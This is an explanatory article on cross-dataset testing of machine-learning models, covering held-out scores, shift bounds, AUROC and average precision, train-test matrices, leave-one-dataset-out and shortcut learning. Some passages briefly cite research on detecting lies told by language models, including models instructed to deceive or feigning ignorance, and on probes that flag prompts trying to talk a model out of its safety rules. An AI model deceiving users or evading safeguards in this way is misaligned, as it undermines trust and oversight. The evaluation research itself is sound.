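# Cross-dataset testing: how scores on other datasets show whether a learned model generalises

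## What does a score on held-out data promise?

Cross-dataset testing checks whether a machine-learning model has learned something general or only the peculiarities of its training data. Researchers train the model on one collection of examples and then score it on a different collection for the same task, often one that other people gathered with other equipment. The two scores can differ widely. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on language models' replies and internal activations. The detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new types, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5.

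The 0.99 was a correct measurement, but it was a poor guide to the 0.67 because of what the ordinary way of scoring a model measures.

### Scoring on fresh examples

A spam filter is a classifier that takes in an email and returns a number, which is higher the more likely the email is to be spam. Its developer picks a threshold, and emails above it go to the junk folder. To train the filter, the developer starts with emails that people have already labelled, called the training set, and an algorithm adjusts the filter until its outputs match the labels. A good score on these emails means little, because a flexible model can memorise them, so the developer sets aside other labelled emails before training, called the test set, and scores the filter on those. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. The developer splits the collection into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores on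 the fifth, repeats this until each part has served once as the test set, and averages the five scores.

The case for trusting such a score rests on the same-distribution assumption: every example, in training and in testing, is an independent random draw from one fixed probability distribution. Most research in machine learning makes this assumption, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) note in *A theory of learning from different domains*. If it holds, the score on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy over an endless stream of further examples, sometimes too high and sometimes too low but right on average. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, derive the size of the error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random draws. With $n$ test examples, and with probability at least 95%,

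$$|\text{test accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

which comes to 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.4 points for 10,000. Nothing about the model's inner workings enters the formula. Comparing many models costs little too: for 1,000 filters, all fixed before anyone looks at the 10,000 test emails, a margin of 2.3 points holds for every filter at once.

The guarantee holds only if the test examples are fresh. Repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its test score is what Duda and Hart, quoted by Hardt and Recht, called "training on the testing data", and the formula no longer applies.

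A held-out score also applies only to new draws from the same distribution, and what counts as a new draw depends on how the developer split the data. Hardt and Recht describe what may be the first train-test split, from around 1960. Researchers at Bell Labs had scanned letters and digits from 50 writers, and Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs trained a recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. Since no writer was in both groups, his error rate was evidence of how well the recogniser would read new writers' characters, but only if they were scanned the same way.

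MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, was made from an older dataset. In that dataset, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students, so the test showed how well a model trained on one population worked on another. The makers of MNIST mixed the two sources and split them again, so a score on MNIST measures how well a model reads new digits from the same mixture.

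Cross-validation has the same limit, because it reshuffles the same data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows this with detectors of malicious prompts, such as those that try to talk a language model out of its safety rules. The detectors are linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a frozen network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test sets. The prompts in both tests came from the same collections as the training prompts. The probes scored 0.912 on collections kept out of training entirely.

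### When the data come from elsewhere

The source dataset is the collection a model trains on, and a target dataset is a different collection used to test it. The within-dataset score is the model's score on held-out examples from the source. The cross-dataset score is its score on a target that played no part in training or tuning. A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produced the test data.

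Two datasets for the same task can differ in the people or things they sample, the instruments, the labelling rules and the choice of negative examples. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros suspected all of these when image classifiers did badly outside their own datasets. Some datasets favour street scenes and others nature, photographers tend to frame an object in similar ways, and one person may label as "grass" what another labels as "lawn". The negatives got the least attention, though they define what "not a car" means. When Torralba and Efros tested each detector on positives from its own dataset and negatives pooled from six, performance fell by about 20% for three popular datasets, apparently because the detectors mistook unfamiliar negatives for the object. The lie detectors had similar trouble with unfamiliar positives. They were trained on models instructed to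 deceive, and one of the new types of lie came from models that denied knowing the answer when a user had stated a harmful intent. Differences like these matter most for a model that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source dataset for reasons that need not hold elsewhere.

How much can accuracy change, then? Classical theory limits the change by a distance between the two distributions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, write the typical guarantee for a model $f$, a training distribution $D$ and a new distribution $D'$ as

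$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where $d$ may be the total variation distance. To compute it, take every possible set of labelled examples, compare its probability under $D$ with its probability under $D'$, and keep the largest difference. The inequality follows almost at once. The examples that $f$ classifies correctly form one such set, and the probability of that set is the accuracy of $f$, so the accuracy cannot change by more than the largest difference over all sets.

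The inequality is useful when the two distributions are close. At a distance of 0.05, a model with 95% accuracy on the source has at least 90% on the target. At a distance of 0.9, the same model may score anywhere from 5% to 100%, and at a distance of 1, where the distributions have no examples in common, the inequality rules out no score. Large distances also arise easily. If a classifier can correctly identify which of two collections an example came from 95% of the time, on an even mix of the two, the distance between them is at least 0.9.

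Ben-David and colleagues' first theorem says that the error on the target is at most the sum of the error on the source, a distance between the two distributions of inputs, and the disagreement between the two labelling rules. For a spam filter that moves to a new user, those are the filter's old error rate, the difference between the mail the old and new users receive, and the difference in what they regard as spam. This distance is twice the total variation distance, so once the total variation distance reaches one half, the bound is at least 1 and tells us nothing, because an error rate can never exceed 1. The distance also can't be estimated accurately from a finite sample of arbitrary data.

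Their second theorem repairs both faults by counting only the differences between the datasets in regions where two classifiers of the chosen type could disagree. Researchers can approximate such a quantity without labels by training a model to tell source inputs from target inputs. But the repaired bound has an extra term, the lowest combined error that a single classifier of that type can reach on the two datasets. If that term is large, no classifier of the type does well on both, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target. Calculating the term requires target labels, and anyone who has those can score the model on the target directly.

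All of these bounds are upper limits on the change, so a model may also perform equally well on two very different datasets. Miller and colleagues found both large drops and no drop in a set of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals, where the model must say whether a patch contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital with different staining and imaging ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing in a two-way task, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs.

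### Three metrics and their chance levels

Random guessing scores 50% there because the metric is accuracy and the task is balanced. The score from guessing can differ with other metrics or data, and a cross-dataset score means little without knowing it. Suppose the spam filter scores ten emails, four of them spam, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Rank | Filter's score | True label | Share of spam down to this rank |
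|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | not spam | 0/1 |
| 2 | 0.91 | spam | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | spam | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.72 | spam | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.44 | not spam | 3/5 |
| 6 | 0.38 | not spam | 3/6 |
| 7 | 0.31 | spam | 4/7 |
| 8 | 0.22 | not spam | 4/8 |
| 9 | 0.15 | not spam | 4/9 |
| 10 | 0.06 | not spam | 4/10 |

Accuracy is the share of cases on the correct side of the threshold. The filter correctly places three spam emails above the threshold and five ordinary emails below it, so its accuracy is 0.80.

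AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a perfectly reversed one has an AUROC of 0. Four spam and six ordinary emails make 24 pairs of one spam and one ordinary email. If the spam emails are at ranks 2, 3, 4 and 7, the first three each rank above five ordinary emails and the last ranks above three, which gives 18 of 24, or 0.75. The figures for the lie detectors and Fomin's probes are AUROCs.

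Average precision is also computed from the ranking, from the top down. Precision is the share of true positives among the cases a classifier flags. Average precision averages the precision at each positive's rank, here 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, which gives 0.62. The ordinary email at the top lowers the score a lot because it reduces all four terms.

Suppose a guesser replaces the filter and ignores the email, labelling it "spam" with probability $q$. If the share of spam is $p$, the guesser's expected accuracy is $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. This is linear in $q$, so the best such guesser always picks the more common class. On the ten emails, always answering "not spam" gets 0.60. On data with 95% negatives, always answering "negative" gets 0.95.

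That useless classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives every case the same score and every positive-negative pair ties. Random scores also give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the numbers of positives and negatives, because either case in a pair is equally likely to score higher. The AUROC of a single set of random scores can be above or below 0.5, often by a lot when there are only ten cases.

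The usual chance level for average precision is the share of positives, $P/(P+N)$ for $P$ positives and $N$ negatives, because in a random ordering the cases down to any rank contain on average the same share of positives as the whole list. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the example of one positive to ten negatives, where chance is 0.09.

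On short lists this is only an approximation, as Bestgen (2015) points out in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*. Average precision uses the precision only at the ranks of positives, and each positive counts towards the precision at its own rank. If a positive comes first, the precision there is 1, whatever the share of positives. For the ten emails the exact expectation is 0.53 rather than 0.40, so the filter's 0.62 looks much less impressive. With 10,000 emails and the same share of spam, the expectation is 0.4005.

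A model's score can therefore differ between two datasets just because their class balance differs. If every ordinary email appears three times in the list, there are 18 of them and still four spam. The filter ranks the emails as before, so its AUROC stays at 0.75, but its average precision drops from 0.62 to 0.36. Its accuracy rises slightly, to 18 of 22, which is now the same accuracy as always answering "not spam".

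This stability makes AUROC convenient for comparing a source and a target with different shares of positives, but AUROC doesn't show how many of the flagged cases are false alarms, which users care about. For this reason, Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall plots when positives are rare, while *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes that the area under such a plot is always the better metric in that case. The two metrics can differ greatly. In a simulation with few positives in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, the same classifier has an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

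## How is a cross-dataset test run?

Researchers who have several datasets for the same task can test across them with a train-test matrix or with leave-one-dataset-out. To build a matrix, they train one model on each dataset and score every model on held-out examples from every dataset. Six datasets give six models and 36 scores. The table has one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset, so the within-dataset scores lie on the diagonal. For leave-one-dataset-out, they train one model on five of the datasets together, score it on the sixth, and repeat until each dataset has been the test dataset once. This also takes six models but gives only six scores.

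The matrix is better for finding which datasets differ, and in which direction. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is closer to how developers work, since they usually train on all the data they have and then apply the model to new data.

### The 2011 matrix

When Torralba and Efros published their matrix in 2011, almost nobody in image recognition tested models this way. They chose six datasets in active use: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. Annotators had drawn boxes around cars and people in all six. For each object, they set a classification task (does this image contain a car?) and a detection task (which boxes in this image contain a car?).

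Each classification model was trained on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without, then tested on 50 with it and 1,000 without. Each detection model was trained on 100 images with the object and 1,000 without, then tested on 10 with it and 20,000 without. These sizes were the largest that the smaller datasets allowed. Using the same sizes for every dataset prevents the largest dataset from producing the best models just because it has more images. Torralba and Efros ran each test 20 times and averaged the results.

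The scores for "car" classification are below. They are average precisions on a scale of 0 to 100, where chance is about 5.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
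| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** | 26.8 |
| Mean of the other five sources | 10.6 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 34.1 | |

The six scores on the diagonal average 53.4 and the thirty off it average 27.5. Torralba and Efros wrote that a drop of that size would take a method from first place in the PASCAL competition to near the bottom.

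### Reading rows and columns

Each row shows how well models trained on one dataset do on the others. For cars, ImageNet and PASCAL are the best training sets, with averages of 34.4 and 32.6 on the other datasets. Caltech-101 looks like the worst, because its model's score falls from 96.9 on its own test data to 26.7 on the other datasets.

Each column shows how easy a target dataset is. Models trained on the other five datasets average 39.4 on Caltech-101 but only 10.6 on SUN09, which is not far above guessing. SUN09 is hard even for a model trained on it, which scores 28.2.

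Rows and columns have to be read together, because a fall along a row mixes two things. Write $S_{ij}$ for the score of a model trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$. Then

$$S_{ii} - S_{ij} = (S_{ii} - S_{jj}) + (S_{jj} - S_{ij})$$

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two datasets, each measured with a model trained on it. The second is the points lost by training on a different dataset from the target, because $S_{jj}$ is the target-trained score, the score of the same kind of model trained on the target. The Caltech-101 model drops by 77.4 points when it is tested on PASCAL. Of these points, 61.7 are lost because PASCAL is harder and 15.7 because the model was trained on Caltech-101. The ImageNet model drops by 21.4 points on PASCAL, entirely because PASCAL is harder. It scores 36.0 there, slightly better than the 35.2 of the model trained on PASCAL.

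Averaged over the whole matrix, the first bracket is zero, because every dataset is a source as often as it is a target. Training on a different dataset therefore lowered the score by 25.9 points on average, from 53.4 to 27.5, and differences in difficulty between the datasets do not explain the fall.

The "person" results show why a single row can mislead. The PASCAL model scored 20.7 on its own dataset and averaged 27.1 on the others, and the ImageNet model scored 20.7 and averaged 33.9, but neither model is unusually general. Two easy datasets, Caltech-101 and MSRC, raised the PASCAL model's average. It scored 48.3 and 50.5 on them, while the datasets' own models scored 99.6 and 78.4. On SUN09, LabelMe and ImageNet it scored between 11 and 14, well below its score on PASCAL.

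Torralba and Efros summarised each row by its percentage drop, which was −31% for the PASCAL person model. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, object that a 75% drop from a score of 100 means something different from a 75% drop from a score of 25. They propose dividing the difference between the two scores by 100 and passing the result through a sigmoid function, so that 0.5 means no gap. But a fall from 100 to 60 gets the same value as a fall from 50 to 10, so this measure doesn't show the starting score either, and it is simpler to report both scores.

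### Detectors of AI-written text

The same asymmetry appears in newer work on a different task, detecting AI-written text. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on two benchmark collections. PAN CLEF has essays, news and fiction, and some of its texts are deliberate attempts to disguise the writing style. COLING has shorter, more informational texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv. The detectors used 30 features of a text, such as its paragraph count and how well it compresses.

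The metric was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches. F1 has its own floor, which is the score of a detector that always answers "AI". If a share $p$ of the texts are AI-written, this detector has precision $p$ and recall 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. About 64% of the PAN CLEF test texts and 63% of the COLING test texts are AI-written, so the floors are about 0.78 and 0.77. The table shows them under the scores of XGBoost, a type of model that combines many small decision trees.

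| Trained on | Tested on PAN CLEF | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | 96.94 | 67.23 |
| COLING | 78.56 | 78.53 |
| Nothing (always answers "AI") | 78.4 | 77.1 |

The detector trained on PAN CLEF scores almost 30 points lower on COLING than on PAN CLEF, while the one trained on COLING scores no lower on PAN CLEF than on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING may be the more varied training set, the harder task, or both.

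The columns suggest that COLING is the harder task. On PAN CLEF, the COLING detector scores 18 points below the one trained there, and on COLING, the PAN CLEF detector scores 11 points below the COLING detector. So training on the wrong dataset lowered the score more in the direction with "no loss". The COLING detector's score had little room to fall, since its 78.53 on COLING is barely above the 77.1 for always answering "AI". The best COLING model, a random forest, behaved much like that constant answer, flagging 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in its own test set as AI-written.

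A row describes a type of model as well as a dataset. Pudasaini and colleagues tested their detectors on a third collection, Ghostbuster, where the best single PAN CLEF detector averaged 64.0 and the best COLING detector 78.6. When they combined four classifiers into one, the order reversed, with the PAN CLEF version reaching 94.6 and the COLING version 87.1.

### Leave-one-dataset-out

With $K$ datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, Fomin writes the score for dataset $i$ as

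$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is a model trained on everything except $D_i$. The score of 0.912 for detectors of malicious prompts came from this design, with 17 datasets. It is also standard in image recognition. One common benchmark, VLCS, combines four of the collections that Torralba and Efros used or close relatives of them (PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech and SUN09), and researchers train on three and test on the fourth.

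The hard part is deciding what counts as one dataset. If two collections have a common origin, leaving out only one keeps closely related data in the training set and makes the test too easy. Fomin merged two collections of attempts to extract a secret password because both used the same instructions to the model. Fomin also tried leaving out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of plainly harmful requests, was 71.1% when they were left out one at a time and 44.6% when both were left out together. The higher figure estimates performance on a new collection of a familiar kind of attack, and the lower one on a new kind of attack.

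### Making the labels match

Two datasets rarely have the same list of classes. A detector trained on one may find a vehicle correctly and still get no credit, because its name for the vehicle isn't on the other dataset's list.

In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured how much the handling of mismatched class lists affects scores. They trained the same type of object detector on each of four datasets: COCO (80 classes), Objects365 (365), and the driving datasets Cityscapes (8) and BDD100K (10). They then scored every pair of training and test datasets in two ways. Closed-label scoring counts only classes with the same name in both datasets and discards predictions of any other class. Open-label scoring keeps the predicted boxes but replaces each predicted name with the closest name on the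 test dataset's list, provided that the two are similar enough according to CLIP, a model that places words and images in a common space.

The metric was mean average precision, which averages over the classes and requires a box to overlap the true one closely. Within datasets, scores ranged from 0.198 to 0.402 and averaged 0.319. Open-label scoring raised every cross-dataset score, but only by 0.012 to 0.036, and raised their average from 0.125 to 0.148. The mismatched names this method can detect therefore explain roughly an eighth of the gap between the within-dataset and cross-dataset averages.

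Unclear table labels can make cross-dataset scores ambiguous. Chakraborty and colleagues label the columns of their matrix as training sets but discuss the rows as if those were the training sets. A reader therefore can't be sure which direction between Cityscapes and BDD100K scores 0.275 and which scores 0.025. This doesn't affect the size of the average gain, which is the same in either direction.

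Matching class names is not enough, because the negatives, the images without the object, can still differ between datasets. Tommasi and colleagues trained a cow classifier on one image collection, MSRCORID, using features from a pretrained neural network, and tested it on cows from PASCAL. Average precision was 13.8 with PASCAL's own images as the negatives and 65.2 with negatives from MSRCORID. The cows were the same in both tests, so most of the failure came from the images without cows. Which negatives to use depends on the purpose. If the classifier will run on the target's images, the score with the target's negatives is the relevant one, and the score with the source's negatives helps to explain it.

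### Thresholds, pooling and single-class datasets

AUROC can stay high on a new dataset even when the old threshold no longer works there. In Fomin's tests, the threshold that gave the best F1 was 0.01 on two of the datasets and 0.73 on another. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in Enron, both harmless collections. A user has to set a threshold before seeing the new data, so the fair procedure is to choose it on source data, apply it unchanged to the new data, and report the resulting error rates next to the AUROC.

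A second choice is whether to pool the examples from all targets or score each target separately. Pooling can make a model's score misleadingly high or low. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size, and a model gives every example in A a score of 0.8 and every example in B a score of 0.2. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each dataset, because it doesn't separate positives from negatives in either. But if 90% of A is positive and 90% of B is negative, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, because the model only has to recognise the dataset. Torralba and Efros showed that a classifier can often guess which dataset an image came from. Conversely, a model that ranks the examples within each dataset perfectly can get a poor pooled score if its outputs run higher on one dataset than on another. In leave-one-dataset-out, a different model scores each target, so pooling also treats the outputs of different models as if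 they were on the same scale.

Fomin's pooled AUROC is 0.912, but the separate AUROCs on the six datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts run from 0.655 to 0.994. An average over targets can also hide a target on which the model fails. The average can depend on whether it counts every dataset equally or every example equally, although in this case the two gave similar accuracies, 80.6% and 81.8%.

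The other eleven of Fomin's datasets each contain only one class, with six entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. AUROC is undefined for such a dataset because there are no pairs of malicious and harmless examples to compare. Accuracy on a malicious-only dataset is recall, and on a harmless-only dataset it is one minus the false-alarm rate. A detector that labels every example malicious scores 100% accuracy on all six malicious datasets.

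Pudasaini and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their detectors on text from newer language models, because the test set had no human text. The COLING random forest missed only 3.4% of the texts by GPT-5.2, while the PAN CLEF detector missed 23.3%. But the COLING random forest had also flagged about three quarters of the human texts in its own dataset, so its lower miss rate doesn't show that it is the better detector. A single-class dataset is still useful, but its error rate means little without the error rate on the other class at the same threshold.

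### Tuning on the target

It is easy to tune on the target without noticing, for example by trying twenty settings and reporting the one that did best there.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy rises when settings are chosen using test scores. They used NICO++, a collection of photos grouped by context, such as grass, water or dim light, and trained on three contexts and tested on the other three. Accuracy on the new contexts averaged 74.28% when they chose the settings using held-out images from the training contexts, and 75.54% when they chose the settings with the best test score for each new context. Cheating of this kind could easily decide which method wins, because eight of the ten methods they compared on NICO++ under the standard protocol were within 1.6 points of each other. The gain fell from 1.26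 points to 0.72 when they had to choose one group of settings for all three new contexts, so they recommend testing every trained model on several targets.

Fomin's study has a mild case of the problem, because for the Gemma and Qwen models Fomin chose which layer the probe reads by its accuracy on the left-out datasets. The cross-dataset scores for those models are therefore probably somewhat too high. The choice of layer matters, as accuracy on left-out datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers and positions Fomin tried on Llama-3.1-8B. For that model, Fomin kept the final layer as a default, even though an earlier layer did slightly better. The bias doesn't threaten the main conclusion, since it makes the gap between cross-validation and cross-dataset scores look smaller than it is.

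In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers can keep the test dataset out of the choice of settings by running a second loop inside the first. With six datasets, they set the sixth aside and leave out each of the other five in turn, training on the remaining four. They pick the settings with the best average score on the left-out datasets, retrain on all five, and score the sixth once. This takes minutes for linear probes. For large networks it may take too much compute, and researchers then have to choose settings on held-out data from the source datasets.

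### Copies and data the model has already seen

Datasets often take examples from the same places, so an example in the target may also be in the source. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies across datasets, all of them in datasets that contain only harmless prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out doesn't remove this leak when the copy is in another dataset that stays in training, though Fomin suggests it does. Removing the copies first is the only reliable fix.

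Pretraining creates a less visible version of the same problem. Many classifiers are built on a network already trained on a huge collection, which may include the target. Yu and colleagues found signs of this in image recognition, where most models start from weights trained on ImageNet photos. They compared retraining only the network's last layer, which relies much more on the ImageNet weights, with retraining the whole network. Retraining only the last layer scored higher when the target was PASCAL photos (77.2% against 73.5%), but far lower when the target was sketches, which look nothing like ImageNet photos (45.9% against 77.1%). A good score on new photos may therefore come more from ImageNet than from the source datasets.

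Language models train on much of the public internet, where most benchmarks are available. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit by the developers of Llama 2, who found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words or code. They found at least one for every exercise in MBPP, a set of Python problems, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces benchmark. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true figures could be higher. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word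 in the training data, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed. None of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

Such duplicates can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Its accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed flat. This suggests the model had learned MuSR rather than reasoning, but Olmo 3 was near chance on TrueDetective to begin with (28%, against 24% for guessing), so it may have been unable to improve there. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, while reworded MBPP problems raised the score on a different coding benchmark, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, so in that case the learning did carry over. In a more realistic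 test, with four duplicates of each seen problem per 10,000 training examples, three models ended with accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates.

These experiments measured the models' own answers, so they don't show how much earlier exposure helps a probe that reads a model's activations. Still, a probe's target can't count as fully new if the underlying network has seen it. Exposure is hard to check when developers keep their training data secret, because outsiders have to infer it from the model's behaviour. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that such signals can be weak in modern models. It is safer to use at least one target that didn't exist, or wasn't public, when the network was trained. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well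 above chance, which is in effect a small cross-dataset test.

### A short protocol

1. Define the task and the positive class in one sentence, and check that each dataset's labels and negatives fit the definition.
2. Remove examples that appear in more than one dataset, and merge datasets that share an origin.
3. If the model builds on a pretrained network, find out which targets were public before its training data ended, and add one that wasn't.
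4. Train on equal numbers of examples from each dataset for a matrix, or on all datasets but one for leave-one-dataset-out.
5. Choose the settings and the threshold with source data only, then score each target once.
6. Work out what a constant answer and a random ranking would score on each target.
7. Train the same kind of model on each target as well, to see how much signal is there to find.
8. Publish the score for every target, with the axes clearly labelled, and give both error rates at the carried-over threshold.

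## Why does a model that does well on its own dataset fail on others?

Training keeps any feature that helps predict the labels in the source dataset, even one unrelated to the task. If such an unrelated feature, called a shortcut, doesn't predict the labels in another dataset, the model scores lower there. A small example with two features shows how far the score can fall.

### A worked example

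Suppose a model identifies photos of cows from two numbers per photo. The shape number measures how cow-like the animal's outline is, and it is the real cause of the label. The grass number measures how green the background is, and it is a shortcut, because the source dataset mostly shows cows in fields. Within each class, the two numbers are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance 1. On average, the shape number is 1 higher for cows than for other animals, and the grass number is 2 higher. The model's score is the shape number plus twice the grass number.

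One formula gives the AUROC of any model like this. A linear model with weights $w$ gives an example with features $x$ the score $w \cdot x$. The formula also uses $d$, the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives, and $S$, the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of the features. The formula assumes that both classes have the same $S$.

A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian features is itself Gaussian. So the scores in each class have a Gaussian distribution with variance $w^\top S w$, and the positives' mean score is $w \cdot d$ higher than the negatives'. Now draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference is Gaussian too. Its mean is $w \cdot d$ and its variance is $2\,w^\top S w$, because the variances of independent quantities add up. The AUROC is the probability that this difference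 is above zero, which for a Gaussian depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top S w}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández, 2024) derives the version for classes with different covariance matrices, which replaces $2S$ with the sum of the two matrices.

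For the cow model, $d$ and $w$ are both $(1, 2)$, and $S$ is the identity matrix. So $w \cdot d$ and $w^\top S w$ are both $1 + 4 = 5$, and the AUROC is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{10}) = \Phi(1.58) = 0.94$.

The table gives the same model's scores on other datasets, where the classes still differ by 1 in the shape number but the grass number follows a different pattern. It also gives the scores of a model that uses only shape and of a model trained on each dataset.

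| Dataset | Separation by grass | Model with weights 1 and 2 | Shape only | Trained on that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Shortcut absent | 0 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut reversed, weaker | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Shortcut fully reversed | −2 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Where cows and other animals have equally green backgrounds, the model scores 0.62, below the 0.76 it could get from shape alone. The shape number has the same weight as before, but the grass number now adds only noise, and because its weight is 2, it accounts for four fifths of the variance in the score.

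If the other animals' backgrounds are slightly greener than the cows' (by 0.5), the contributions from grass and shape cancel and the model scores 0.50. If the grass is fully reversed, the model puts most pairs in the wrong order. A model trained on the reversed dataset scores 0.94, but only because it has learned the opposite shortcut. So a high score from a model trained on the target dataset shows that the target contains plenty of signal, but some of that signal may be a shortcut.

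A shortcut can also keep helping a model after a mild shift. The model with both features beats the shape-only model whenever grass separates the classes by more than 0.62, less than a third of the separation in the source. So a good score on a similar dataset is weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

### Why held-out data from the source cannot reveal a shortcut

A weight of 2 on the grass is the right choice for the source dataset. Bianco and colleagues show that when the classes share a covariance matrix, the weights with the highest AUROC are proportional to $S^{-1}d$, which here means 1 and 2. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) shows that for Gaussian classes of this kind, no nonlinear combination does better than the best linear one. A developer who compared the two models on held-out photos would see an AUROC of 0.94 for the one with the shortcut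 and 0.76 for the other, and would keep the first. Collecting more photos from the same source wouldn't help, because it would only bring the weights closer to 1 and 2.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned the location of the shapes.

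A network can solve the original task in at least three ways, by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules do well on held-out pictures from the source, so you can't tell from the test score which one the network uses. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended rule either. The network's design can matter, though, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut because it applies the same filters at every position.

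In the cow example, the model keeps its weight on the real cause, but in a deep network, learning the shortcut can also damage what the network has learned about the real cause. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) measured the two effects separately in image models and found that shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly to forgetting the real feature. The problem was spread over the whole network, so there may be no single layer to repair.

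### Datasets have recognisable signatures

Many differences between datasets are hard to spot. The standard way to find out whether they exist is to train a classifier to guess which dataset an example came from. Torralba and Efros called this "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 image datasets, trained a linear classifier to name the source, and tested it on 300 other images from each. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

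A classifier can tell which dataset an image came from partly because datasets show different things, such as street scenes or single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped images of cars from five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The cars in Caltech-101 were mostly shown from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of the cars in LabelMe.

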